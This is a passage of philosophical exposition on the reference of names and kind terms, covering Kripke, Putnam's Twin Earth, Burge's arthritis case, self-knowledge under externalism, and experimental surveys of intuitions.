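Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, thought that experimenters should study how people use names, not what they think about reference. They had participants produce the names themselves, and reported that the results "count decisively" against classical description theories. They also asked whether sentences such as "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief and a liar" were true, and between 81% and 96% of American answers agreed with Kripke.

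Even these answers may not reveal how names work. In *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, Toorman and Haukioja replaced the names in the stories with words for tools and games. In one story, students learn that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but the instruments actually measure the spectrum of light. Whether something is a magnometer presumably depends on what it is for, not on a chain going back to a naming. Yet 105 British participants gave the supposedly Kripkean answer to such stories about as often as earlier participants had for names. Toorman and Haukioja suspect that people may be repeating the narrator, who has told them that Gödel stole the proof. Or people may now associate "Gödel" with "the man who stole the proof", in which case a descriptivist would predict the same answer.

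Their larger second experiment had less uniform results. On the original Gödel story, 74% of participants agreed with Kripke, compared with 49% on the tool version and 31% on the game version. The name therefore made a difference in that story. But most of the other tool and game stories also produced clear majorities for the "Kripkean" answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the 74% is due to the name.

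Even a survey with a flawless question would not settle whom John is talking about. Kripke allows that a person can choose to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, and that such a person would be referring to Schmidt. The story doesn't rule out that John has made this choice, so participants who disagree may be imagining him differently. Surveys could show how many people use a name in each way, but only if the questions were about names the participants already use. The student with the flowers, on hearing about the fraud, might well take them to Schmidt's grave instead. Asking whether the student regards this as a change of plan would be more informative than asking where the flowers go.

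## Water, elms and beeches: meaning a kind of thing one cannot describe correctly

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam admits that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his idea of each was the same, something like "a common deciduous tree". But if he had ordered an elm from a nursery and received a beech, he could rightly have complained, because he would have asked for an elm, even though nothing he could have said about elms would have ruled out a beech.

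A chain of other speakers may connect Putnam with the word "elm", as with the student who knows nothing true about Gödel. While "Gödel" stands for one man, "elm" applies to every elm, past, present or future, including those nobody has seen. Putnam describes two ways a word can apply to all members of a kind when the speaker can't say what distinguishes them. One relies on samples and the other on experts.

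### Two liquids in 1750

The extension of a term is the set of things it is true of. Putnam thinks that traditional theories of meaning combine two assumptions:

1. Knowing what a term means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, one that a person could be in whatever else existed.
2. The meaning of a term determines its extension.

Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must use a term for the same things. Putnam's counterexample is set on Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst, and is called "water". But it isn't H₂O; it has a long and complicated formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ.

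In 1750, Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth with the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue. Nobody on either planet knows the chemistry of what they call "water". Putnam holds that Oscar's word already applies only to H₂O, and his double's only to XYZ, though nobody could discover the difference for about another fifty years. If he is right, the two assumptions cannot both be true.

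Oscar's word can exclude XYZ, even though nobody could have told the liquids apart, because of what people mean when they teach it. Suppose someone points to a glass and tells a child, "This is water." The teacher means the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Neither of them has to know what makes two samples the same liquid, which may take chemists centuries to find out. The teacher does assume that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what people call "water", and will withdraw the lesson if it turns out to hold gin.

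Putnam states the rule in terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have been:

In any possible world, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as *this* is in the actual world.

If the rule ended "as *this* is in W", XYZ would be water in any world where it filled the glass. On Putnam's version, a world whose lakes contain only XYZ has no water, even if its inhabitants call XYZ "water".

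Putnam supports this with the case of a lump of metal that nobody in ancient Greece could have distinguished from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold. But Putnam thinks that if we had shown him that it behaved unlike his other gold, perhaps by separating into two metals when melted, he would have concluded that it might not be gold. By Kripke's withdrawal test, Archimedes had misapplied his word, and the word did not simply mean "whatever passes our tests".

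The samples don't always share one hidden structure. "Jade" applies to two minerals with different compositions. Putnam says there would have been two kinds of water if XYZ had been as plentiful on Earth as H₂O. If the samples had nothing important in common except their appearance, appearance would determine what belonged to the kind.

### Leaving it to the experts

Samples alone don't explain what Putnam means by "elm", since he may have been pointing at beeches all his life. His word applies to elms because other people can tell the two trees apart, and he uses the word for whatever they use it for. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings and some sell them, but only a few need to know how to test the metal. The rest can talk about gold by relying on those few. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than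 to a hammer, which one person can use.

Putnam supposes that Twin Earth's pots and pans are made of molybdenum, and that the words "aluminium" and "molybdenum" are switched there. A metallurgist on either planet could easily tell the metals apart, but ordinary speakers couldn't. Two ordinary speakers who are internally alike therefore mean different metals by "aluminium", because they rely on different experts. In the case of water, by contrast, no expert in 1750 could have told it from XYZ, so only the samples could make Oscar and his twin mean different things by "water", unless Oscar was somehow relying on future chemists.

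### When everyone is wrong

Experts can be wrong as well. Putnam imagines that we discover cats have always been robots controlled from Mars. "Cats are animals" would then be false, although everyone believed it and many would have called it part of the meaning of "cat". Putnam thinks we would say that cats had turned out to be robots. For that to be right, we must have been talking about these robots all along and misdescribing them.

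Jerrold Katz thought that if the things we call "cats" turned out to be robots, we should say that there are no cats. He allowed that people might say "Cats have turned out to be robots", but took this as a deviant way of saying that the things they call "cats" are robots. Putnam answers that one could use the same device to explain how people can say anything at all. He also thinks that "There are no cats in the world" would be the strange thing to say, not "Cats have turned out to be robots". It would be right to say there are no cats if we had all been hallucinating them, like pink elephants. Donnellan similarly distinguished mistaking a rock for a man from thinking there is a man where there is nothing at all.

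If Putnam is right, someone who wanted a cat and brought one of these robots home has a cat. The owner may be horrified to learn what it is and no longer want it, but they would then have changed their mind about cats.

### Different thoughts

Putnam wrote that Oscar and his double could be exact duplicates in their thoughts. Tyler Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, argues that they could not. He sets aside the 1750 version, which he finds harder to interpret, and supposes that chemists on both planets know the formulas but that Adam and his double have never heard of them. Each thinks the words "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope." Adam hopes that there is some water nearby. His double, Burge says, hopes that there is some *twater*, a word Burge coins for XYZ. These hopes have different contents, so the difference is in the men's minds and not just in what their words stand for.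 (Their bodies can't be exact duplicates, because human bodies contain water, but Burge notes that the argument works equally well with aluminium.)

Burge accepts that someone's state of mind can stay the same while the thing it applies to changes. Alfred believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If we had secretly replaced it with one that looked the same but was rotten inside, his belief would have been false, but his state of mind would have been no different. Putnam's remarks make the two men's case look similar, as if they had the same thought and merely applied it to different liquids, because he says that "water" is partly indexical and means something like "stuff that is the same liquid as the water around here". But "here" refers to a new place when the speaker travels. If "water" worked that way, Adam could fly to Twin Earth, point to a stream of XYZ and correctly call it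 water, whereas by Putnam's own account he would be wrong.

Burge also doubts that the double could have acquired the concept of water. The double has never come across water or met anyone who has, and no word in his language means water. If his thoughts were about water, many of his ordinary beliefs would be false, such as the belief that the stuff in his glass is water. Adam's matching beliefs are true, and it would be odd to count the double as mistaken when he learned his word in the same way. Suppose a joker tells each of them, "Water lacks oxygen." Adam comes to believe something false, but his double comes to believe something true if XYZ contains no oxygen.

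According to Burge, Adam could probably think about water if he had contact with it but belonged to no community, or if there were no water but his community had the right chemical theory. He could not if he were ignorant of chemistry and had neither contact with water nor such a community. So either samples of water or other speakers seem to be enough to make up for Adam's ignorance.

Externalism is the view that a thought's content, or what the thought is about, depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or community. This view has become very widely accepted. The New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Sarah Sawyer as saying, "We're all externalists now."

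### Wanting a glass of water

Burge's example is a hope, but the argument applies equally to wanting. Suppose Adam wants a glass of water. His desire is de dicto, since any glass of water will do. As with wanting just any sloop, the description in the desire determines what would fulfil it. But what fits the description "water" depends on facts about Adam's surroundings that he doesn't know.

Suppose someone moves Adam to Twin Earth while he sleeps and gives him a glass of XYZ when he wakes. He drinks it, his thirst goes away, and he feels satisfied. If Burge is right about the content of Adam's thoughts, Adam wanted water and did not get any.

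That may sound pedantic, since most people who ask for water just want a drink. If we told Adam what was in the glass, he would probably say that it had done just as well. In that case he wanted water to quench his thirst, and XYZ fulfilled the desire that mattered to him. Putnam allows that people may sometimes call XYZ "water" if they are using it as water. But suppose Adam had promised his daughter a jar of water for a chemistry lesson. On learning that the jar held XYZ, he would say that he still had to find her some water. In both cases, what he says after learning the facts is better evidence of what he wanted than his contentment beforehand, because he would have felt the same whichever desire he had.

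### Which kind?

A glass of water is a sample of many kinds, including liquids, drinks, compounds of hydrogen and things that put out fires. Pointing at the glass does not select one of these kinds, a difficulty philosophers call the "qua problem". *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Koch and Wiegmann, 2022) notes that causal theories of kind terms need an answer to it. Since pointing does not select the kind, something about the speaker apparently must.

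Part of Putnam's answer is that the speaker supplies a general category, as in "this *liquid* is water". Two samples are the same liquid if they have the same important physical properties, and Putnam says that which properties are important depends on people's interests. The important properties are normally the ones that explain how the liquid behaves.

This concedes only a little to descriptivism. The speaker needs a rough idea of what sort of thing the word is for, but Oscar and his double can both think "the same liquid as this" while the phrase picks out H₂O for one and XYZ for the other.

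The robot cats are a harder case. If people fixed the meaning of "cat" with the thought "the same *animal* as this", and the thing in front of them was not an animal, the word should have failed to refer to anything. Putnam mentions "fallback" conditions that apply when an assumption behind a definition proves false. The fallback here might be "the same sort of thing as this, whatever sort that is", but that still leaves open which sort is meant. The best reply is probably that the speaker's idea can help settle which kind is meant even if the idea is false, just as someone can refer to a rock while taking it for a man.

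Philosophers also dispute how much interests can explain. Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's belief that kinds have essences, hidden natures that a thing must have to belong to the kind. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that he can't support his own verdict about Twin Earth without them. If chemical structure matters only because of our interests, people who cared only about drinking and washing might have a word "water" that applied to both liquids. That seems right, and it makes Putnam's verdict depend on what speakers intend to track, which is partly a matter for experiment. But it doesn't refute his verdict about people who do care about structure.

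### What the twins have in common

When Adam and his double are thirsty, they both walk to the tap and drink. Many philosophers conclude that what the two do must be explained by something they share, which these philosophers call narrow content: content that depends only on what is inside the thinker. If narrow content fully explains what Adam and his double do, the difference between wanting water and wanting twater may seem to explain nothing about it.

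Two-dimensional theories of meaning offer one account of what the twins share. *To what do psychiatric diagnoses refer?* motivates this approach by noting that a person can know that the drinkable liquid in rivers is water without knowing that it is H₂O, and can imagine discovering that it is something else. So the meaning of "water" seems to include more than the fact that it stands for H₂O. We can think of the extra part as a rule by which the word refers to H₂O if the speaker's surroundings are like Earth and to XYZ if they are like Twin Earth. Adam and his double would then share this rule but live in different surroundings.

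Jacquette (2016), in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, stresses the difference between attempting to refer and succeeding. One could use this distinction to argue that the twins make the same attempt and only the results differ. But we would still need to say what each was attempting to refer to. If the answer is "water" for one and "twater" for the other, the attempts differ too.

Burge questions the objection's assumption that the only serious use of talk about beliefs and desires is to explain an individual's behaviour. We also use it to judge whether people are right, reasonable or successful. He also questions the assumption that the twins behave in the same way because their bodies move in the same way. Finally, he points out that some respectable sciences, such as evolutionary biology, classify things by their relations to their surroundings.

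These replies leave room for narrow content, which may well be the best thing to cite when predicting that Adam will reach for the tap. But a rule that picks out different liquids in different surroundings doesn't by itself determine whether a glass of XYZ fulfils his desire. We also have to say which surroundings count. For someone who has moved from one planet to the other, they could be where he learned the word or where he lives now.

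### What people say about Twin Earth

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether other people agree with Putnam. Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, based experiments on his robot cats. If Putnam is right, people who learn that one supposed cat is a robot should say that it isn't a cat, but people who learn that all cats are robots should still call them cats. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, report that only 58% of the responses in one of the experiments and 76% in the other agreed with the view of Kripke and Putnam. Many participants also contradicted themselves about a supposed cat called Tibby. They gave the same answer, true or false, to the statement that Tibby was a cat but had never been a mammal and to the statement that Tibby was a Martian-controlled robot and not a cat.

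One explanation is that kind words have two senses, one for hidden structure and one for appearance. To test this, Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, gave people a story about a Twin Earth version of water, gold or tigers that looked the same as ours but differed underneath. Participants could say that it was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that it was in one sense but ultimately, considering what it really means to be a member, was not truly one in another. Of the 600 people recruited, 391 passed the comprehension checks. For water, 54% chose the two-sense answer, 25% said it was not water and 21% said it was. The two-sense answer was also the most popular for gold (68%) and tigers (42%). When the liquid also looked different from water, 81% said simply that it was not water.

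So appearance matters to people. But the two-sense answer is closer to Putnam's view, because it contrasts "a sense in which" the liquid is water with what it "really means" to be water. About four in five participants chose an answer according to which the liquid was in some sense not water.

Other experiments gave mixed results. Devitt and Porter describe one by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja in which participants could answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", but only 17% did. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) tested three types of question on 600 people and found no support for the view that these terms have two senses. Its results fitted the view that hidden structure is the only criterion for belonging to a kind. But in the three experiments of *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), people considered both structure and appearance, and their judgements varied by degree, depending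 on how similar a new sample was to familiar ones.

Context may explain some of the disagreement. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue that kind words take different readings in different conversational settings. According to Devitt and Porter, Tobia and colleagues likewise found that people relied more on structure in a scientific context and more on appearance in a legal one.

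Even chemists don't call everything that is mostly H₂O "water". In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) asked 91 Italians, about half of them chemists, to estimate how much H₂O various liquids contain. For liquids that people call water, chemists estimated 96% on average and laypeople 69%. For similar liquids that people don't call water, they estimated 68% and 51%, and the true figure was about 76%. Barbara Abbott replied to earlier results like these that coffee *is* water, but has another name because its impurities are important to us. If she is right, we can't reliably infer what people think a liquid is from what they call it.

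Koch and Wiegmann tested what happens when speakers move. In their story, people from Earth arrive on Twin Earth in 1750, and one of them points to a pond of XYZ and says, "There is water in the pond." She says it again forty years later. In one version the settlers have spent those years drinking XYZ and calling it "water", and in the other they have been asleep. A second experiment used salt instead of water. Each experiment had 200 participants, who had first passed a short training in the difference between what is true and what a speaker believes.

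| Word | The forty years | Said the statement was true on arrival | Said it was true forty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" | Using XYZ daily | 16% | 40% |
| "Water" | Asleep | 13% | 11% |
| "Salt" | Using XYZ daily | 19% | 53% |
| "Salt" | Asleep | 12% | 16% |

When the speaker had just arrived, about 85% of participants agreed with Putnam that the statement was false, far more than in some earlier studies. The training may have removed misunderstandings, as Koch and Wiegmann suspect, but it may also have encouraged participants to look for a hidden fact that the speaker had missed. Many thought that after forty years of daily use the word had come to cover XYZ, though nobody had meant to change its meaning, much as "Madagascar" became the name of the island.

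Participants also said what the speaker was referring to. About half answered XYZ, or both liquids, even on arrival, when most of them judged her statement false. Koch and Wiegmann suggest these people were thinking of speaker's reference, which makes sense because she was talking about the liquid in that pond, whatever her word stood for.

Devitt and Porter wanted people to use a kind term themselves instead of judging someone else's statement. They told participants about medieval biologists who described the "catoblepas", a bull-like animal with scales, poisonous breath and a head too heavy to lift. No such animal existed, but the biologists had been watching wildebeest and misdescribing them. Devitt and Porter hoped the answers would favour the causal theory, but they found signs that both the description and the causal history mattered, and concluded that no single theory fits all kind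 terms. They also doubted their test, because participants contradicted themselves about a word they had just learned.

The biologists themselves might have disagreed about what they meant. If they had been shown a wildebeest up close, one might have said that the catoblepas had no scales after all, and another that the catoblepas did not exist.

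## Arthritis in the thigh: having a thought one only partly understands

Burge (1979) argues in *Individualism and the mental* that someone can be thinking about arthritis even if they get its definition wrong. We might expect them to be thinking about something else, because the meaning of "arthritis" doesn't depend on a hidden structure that scientists have yet to find. Anyone today can look up what arthritis is in a dictionary, whereas Oscar couldn't have looked up what water is made of in 1750. According to *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Tyler Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the word covers an assortment of diseases that have only their symptoms in common, so nobody could fix its meaning by pointing to a swollen knuckle and saying "that kind of thing".

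### One patient in two communities

Burge's thought experiment has three steps. In the first, an intelligent man who speaks English well has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks, correctly, that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. When he tells his doctor about this fear, the doctor replies that arthritis can't occur in the thigh, because it is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

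In the second step, we imagine that the man's life was exactly the same until he told the doctor about his fear. He has the same body and the same aches, and he has heard and said the same words. Only the people around him are different. Their doctors and informed laypeople also use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, including the one in his thigh, and their dictionaries define the word that way. Philosophers often call this wider group of ailments "tharthritis".

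In the third step, Burge argues that the man in the imagined community doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. The people he learned the word "arthritis" from don't mean arthritis by it, he has no other word for arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the idea. He believes correctly that he has tharthritis in his thigh, whereas the actual patient believes falsely that he has arthritis there.

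Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so Burge concludes that the contents of his thoughts depend partly on his community. The doctor's correction doesn't create the difference, since, as Burge points out, the man could have died as soon as he mentioned his fear.

### A mistake about what arthritis is

The zoo visitor who calls an aardvark a pig is wrong about one animal but knows what pigs are. Burge's patient is wrong about what arthritis is, so the doctor can correct him without examining his thigh. If he had mistaken a sprained wrist for an arthritic one, the doctor would have had to examine it.

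The case also differs from that of Alfred in *Other Bodies*, who thinks the same thing, that it is wholesome, about a different apple. Here the man thinks different things about the same thigh in the two communities.

People ordinarily credit the patient with a belief about arthritis, even though he mistakenly thinks it can occur in the thigh. The doctor does so by telling him "You can't have arthritis there", which contradicts him only if he believes he has arthritis there. Sorgiovanni (2019), in *Wittgensteinian content-externalism*, identifies two assumptions behind this practice. The first is that people can have thoughts involving concepts they misunderstand, and the second is that they can do so by deferring to experts, using a word with the intention that it mean what the experts mean by it.

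The evidence that the patient defers is how he takes correction. Burge, quoted by Sorgiovanni, writes that such a person "typically admits his mistake, changes his views, and leaves it at that". The patient doesn't protest that he meant something else by "arthritis" and was right about his thigh. By Kripke's withdrawal test, he had misapplied the common word rather than used a word of his own.

Burge does not think we should always take people's words literally, however badly they misuse them. If an otherwise sensible person thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink, we wouldn't say he believes he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. But the patient knows a good deal about arthritis, and his mistake is about which conditions the word covers.

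### Other accounts of what he believed

Burge's argument is not a proof. As Sawyer (2003) notes in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, other interpretations of the patient are consistent with individualism, Burge's name for the view that a person's thoughts don't depend on their surroundings in this way. But these interpretations require us to reinterpret much of what people ordinarily say about one another's beliefs. Burge discusses several, and three matter most here.

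One objection to Burge is that the patient is mistaken only about a word. On this view, he believes, perhaps truly, that he has a certain kind of ache in his thigh, and he believes falsely that it is called "arthritis". Burge doesn't deny that the patient is wrong about the word. But a person can be wrong about both a word and a disease, and the patient was afraid that a disease had spread. If he had been wrong only about the word, the doctor's answer would have corrected his vocabulary without changing his opinion of his thigh, but after hearing it he no longer knows what is wrong with his leg.

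The second is that he uses the word "arthritis" to express a private concept that applies to aches in the thigh, so his belief was true. Burge replies that the patient is willing to check his belief, as well as his usage, against what the doctor or a dictionary says, and doesn't complain of being misunderstood when he is corrected. Someone with a private concept would have reason to complain. If I say there is a robin in the garden and you tell me that ornithologists don't call that bird a robin, I may have a good idea of the bird and only need a new name for it.

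Sorgiovanni describes a subtler version, due to Hans-Johann Glock and John Preston. They admit that we would naturally say the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh. But they think that if asked exactly what he believes, we would say he believes he has some rheumatoid inflammation there. He may well believe this too. Yet after seeing the doctor, he could stop believing that the trouble is arthritis and still believe that it is some rheumatoid inflammation. So these are different beliefs, and the more exact report leaves out the one about arthritis.

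The third is that his belief is indefinite, so that there is no fact about whether it concerned arthritis or tharthritis. But the patient and his doctor agree on how to find out whether the belief is true, that it is false, and that he has had arthritis in his wrists for years. A belief that both of them can assess so easily does not seem indefinite. Someone who hears the definition and has no idea whether to take back what they said may have an indefinite belief, but Burge's patient is not in that position.

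### Is the mistake about a concept at all?

Individualists usually either say that the patient has a private concept or accept what Burge says about ordinary belief and rely on narrow content instead. In 2001, Åsa Wikforss proposed a third response, which Sawyer explains and criticises. Wikforss agrees that the patient shares his doctor's concept but denies that the patient's mistake is conceptual.

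The proposal relies on Burge's own view that "arthritis occurs only in the joints" is the experts' best account of arthritis, and that their account could be wrong. So someone who rejects it may fully understand the concept and may even be right. Wikforss suggests that the imagined community could be our own in the future, after medical discoveries have convinced the experts that arthritis can also affect the ligaments. The two communities would then have different theories about the same disease, and the patient would have the same concept in both.

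This could certainly happen, since doctors do change their minds about a disease while still talking about the same disease. But Sawyer replies that Burge described a different case, stipulating that "arthritis" in the actual community correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. Wikforss has shown that the patient and his neighbours might be unable to tell which case they are in, but not that the two cases are the same. Sawyer's reply seems right, and it suggests that whether we call the patient's mistake "conceptual" matters less than both sides suppose. If each community is right about what its own word applies to, and the words apply to different ailments, then the words can't express the same concept either way.

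Sawyer also argues that nobody misunderstands a word in another of Burge's thought experiments. A man can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone and knows that people take them to be furniture for sitting on. But he comes to suspect that everyone is wrong, and that sofas are really works of art or religious objects. He proposes sensible tests of his theory, and these would show that it is false. His double lives where the things that look like sofas really are works of art or religious objects, and would collapse if a person of normal weight sat on them. The double has the same doubts, and he is right. Burge holds that the first man has false beliefs about sofas, while his double has no beliefs about sofas.

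So Burge's general conclusion doesn't depend on incomplete understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that his arguments rely on the more modest fact that people can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. But Sorgiovanni points out that the objects around the two men in the sofa case ultimately separate them, rather than how other people talk, so the case is an argument for the influence of physical surroundings. The patient with the aching thigh, who does misunderstand "arthritis", is still the better example of how other people's use of a word can affect what someone thinks.

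### How far the argument reaches

In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey (1993) argues that even if Burge is right about the patient, the case shows much less than many philosophers have supposed. McKinsey imagines Arthur, a specialist whose community has no word for arthritis and who has worked out the concept through research. Arthur believes that arthritis is painful, and this belief doesn't depend on how anyone else uses a word. So a community's usage can help determine what someone believes only if that person's own grasp of the concept is inadequate.

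On this account, someone can believe that arthritis is painful either by fully understanding what arthritis is, as Arthur does, or by belonging to a community that has a word for it. Psychologists interested only in the first case can say that a person believes something "with complete understanding".

Burge had tried to extend the argument to people with complete understanding by reversing the experiment. This time, the man rightly thinks that "arthritis" applies only to joints. In the imagined community, where doctors use the word more widely, he has the same opinion and is surprised when they tell him that he has "arthritis" in his thigh. Burge says that the notion the man and his doctor would use there is not that of arthritis. McKinsey finds this absurd. If you understood arthritis perfectly and went to bed early on the night the Society of Rheumatologists voted to apply the word to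 every rheumatoid ailment, you surely wouldn't lose your concept of arthritis overnight because everyone else heard the news and changed their usage.

You surely don't, but you learned the word from people who used it only for joints, and the man in the reversed case never met such people. When you heard about the vote, you would also say that the doctors had changed the word's meaning, whereas he would say that he had been wrong. So the story of the vote doesn't refute Burge's claim about the reversed case, although Burge gives little argument for it.

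McKinsey's limit on the original case is more convincing. The argument still applies widely, because few of us completely understand most of the words we use. Burge describes partial understanding as common or even normal. If we reported only the beliefs and wishes that people completely understand, we could say very little about anyone who wants a mortgage or fears a recession.

### Whose usage counts?

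Donald Davidson once made a mistake like the patient's. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), he recounts that he used to think arthritis was an inflammation of the joints caused by calcium deposits, and didn't know that gout also counted as arthritis. When a doctor told him, wrongly, that he had gout, he believed he had gout but not that he had arthritis.

Suppose Davidson and a better-informed friend both say, "Carl has arthritis." According to Burge, they express the same belief. Davidson disagrees. Someone relaying their opinions to a doctor trying to diagnose Carl could mislead the doctor by saying only that both believe Carl has arthritis. A careful person would add, "But Davidson thinks arthritis must be caused by calcium deposits." For Davidson, the need to add this shows that the simple report was not quite right. We often take people at their word because it is easy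 and little is at stake, but what a person means by a sentence depends on what else they believe.

Davidson anticipates the answer that the simple report is correct but misleading. Burge could also point to the addition, which uses the word "arthritis" to attribute to Davidson a false belief about arthritis. If Davidson had meant "inflammation of the joints caused by calcium deposits" by the word, his belief that arthritis must be caused by calcium deposits would have been trivially true, and the caller should have said that he wasn't talking about arthritis. So the careful report fits Burge's view at least as well as Davidson's.

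Davidson has a better argument about responsibility. Burge observes that people hold themselves to their community's standards when they misuse a word. Davidson agrees, but doubts that this shows what they meant. Someone who signs a contract may be bound by a term they misunderstood, even though they never intended to agree to what it requires. Similarly, we can hold people to the public meaning of their words without supposing that it was the content of their thoughts.

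However, someone surprised by a contract's terms usually says, "That isn't what I meant to agree to." The patient instead says he was wrong about his thigh. He accepts the public meaning of "arthritis" as the standard for what he believed as well as what he said.

Jackman, in *Individualism and Interpretation*, argues that Davidson didn't need to disagree with Burge about the patient. Davidson tended to conflate two views. The first, which Jackman calls ascriptional individualism, holds that what people mean by their words never depends on how others use them. The second, methodological individualism, holds that other people's usage matters only if the speaker takes it to matter. Davidson's theory requires only the second, and the patient does take his doctor's usage to matter. By contrast, someone who insists on calling stools "chairs", and warns listeners about it, has no false beliefs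 about chairs.

Davidson accepted that experts can settle what most people refer to by "elm", but he added that this couldn't be true of everyone. If everybody meant by "elm" whatever other people meant by it, the word would refer to nothing.

Jackman paraphrases the patient's remark roughly as "I know there is this disease you doctors call 'arthritis', and I think I have it in my thigh." The patient needn't have put it to himself like that. The beliefs he keeps and the ones he gives up when they conflict show that he intends to follow the doctor. But Jackman thinks the same man may mean something different when he complains to his brother that the cold makes his arthritis worse. He may then be talking only about the pain in his knuckles and his thigh, and have no interest in what doctors call it.

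This is plausible about the complaint but less clear about the fear, which the patient presumably had before he saw the doctor. If he told his brother about the fear at breakfast and his doctor at noon, he would think he had told them the same thing. It would be odd if he had expressed a fear of tharthritis to one and a fear of arthritis to the other. Jackman can reply that what the patient fears depends on whose usage he relies on, rather than whom he is talking to, and that he may rely on doctors' usage even when he is alone. A man who lies awake wondering whether his arthritis has spread is probably wondering about the disease his doctor diagnosed years ago. But if he only wants the ache to stop, the name of the disease may matter very little to him.

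Jackman's account seems to reconcile the two sides best. The community helps determine what the patient thinks because he intends to use the word as others do. That intention is his own, even though he doesn't know everything that follows from it.

### Can he know what he thinks?

If the contents of the patient's thoughts depend on his community, it may seem that he would need a dictionary to find out what he is thinking. He can't tell by reflection whether he is having a thought about arthritis or about tharthritis, because everything would seem the same to him in either community. Davidson took this to be a serious objection to Burge. People normally know what they believe, want and intend without evidence, whereas others need evidence to know it. But if Burge is right, Davidson argues, anyone confused about the public meaning of a word is also confused about the beliefs they express with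 it.

Burge answered this kind of worry in 1988. In a passage that Jackman quotes in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Burge says that a judgement about one's own present thought "simply inherits the content of the first order thought". Suppose that the patient thinks, "I am thinking that arthritis is painful." To think this, he has to think that arthritis is painful, and he uses the same concept in the thought and in his report of it. In the imagined community, he would be thinking that tharthritis is painful, and he would judge that he was thinking that. Whatever connects the thought with a disease also connects the report with it, so the thought and the report cannot be about different diseases. He doesn't need to know what makes this possible, just as people can see a table without knowing how vision works.

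*Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), a set of course notes, summarises Paul Boghossian's criticisms of this answer, which include three limits on its scope. The judgement makes itself true only if it is about a thought that the person is having at that moment, so it doesn't guarantee what people say about their standing beliefs and desires, or about what they thought yesterday. Nor does it work for every current state. In Boghossian's example, judging that I am afraid of something doesn't make me afraid of it, and fear is what the patient reports to his doctor.

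But we can separate the attitude from its content. The patient might think he is afraid when he is only curious. He could not so easily be wrong that his attitude concerns *arthritis* in his thigh, because the word in his report and the concept in his fear get their meaning from the same community. The same applies to wanting and intending. Burge's answer explains how people can say what they want without first checking what their words mean, though it doesn't show that they know whether they really want it.

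### Moving without noticing

The best-known objection to Burge's answer involves someone who changes communities without noticing. Philosophers usually tell the story about water and Twin Earth, and call it "slow switching". In a version about the patient, someone moves him in his sleep to the community where people use "arthritis" for tharthritis. At first his word still means arthritis. But after years of talking to his new neighbours and doctors, he comes to mean tharthritis, as they do. If we asked him whether his concept had changed, he would say no.

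Boghossian turned this story into an argument about memory. Adapted to the patient from the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), it goes like this:

1. If the patient has forgotten nothing, then he still knows whatever he knew before the move.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He does not know now that he was having thoughts about arthritis before the move.
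4. So he did not know it at the time.

If this argument works, Burge's self-confirming judgements weren't knowledge. But the first premise is doubtful if Burge is right about concepts, because forgetting may not be the only way to lose knowledge. If the patient no longer has the concept of arthritis because his surroundings have changed, he can't think that he used to have thoughts about arthritis, so he has lost that knowledge however good his memory is.

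Another reply is that the possibility of a switch matters only if switches are a real risk. As Jackman says, I can know that my parents are in the room even though I couldn't distinguish them from perfect duplicates on another planet. Some philosophers answer that switches do happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "chicory" and "endive", which British and American speakers use with opposite meanings. An American who settles in Britain might gradually come to mean a different salad vegetable by "endive" without realising it. Jackman doubts that this is common. Americans may accept an English person's correction only because they don't know the two countries use the word differently, and a visitor who has hardly talked about chicory has probably not changed concepts.

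Jackman also argues that individualists have the same problem in a worse form. After the doctor corrects him, the patient says that he used to believe, falsely, that he had arthritis in his thigh. On the private-concept view, he used to believe, truly, that he had tharthritis there, and he changed his concept when he accepted the correction. So he is now wrong about what he believed an hour ago, although he has forgotten nothing. We could ask, as Boghossian does about slow switching, whether he ever knew what he believed. This would happen whenever people accepted a correction to their use of a word, which they do much more often than they move between communities without knowing it. Burge can explain a mistake after a switch by the person's ignorance of having moved. The individualist has no similar explanation, because the patient isn't wrong about where he is or what has happened to him.

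The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes a further argument of Burge's, that people can examine their own reasons critically only if they know what they think. When the doctor explains what arthritis is, the patient has to recognise which of his beliefs is in doubt. If he didn't know what he believed, he couldn't sensibly give up the belief about his thigh and keep the one about his wrists. Burge thinks that this entitles people to rely on their judgements about their own thoughts even after a slow switch, though it is less clear why the entitlement should hold in that case.

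### Knowing the thought and explaining it

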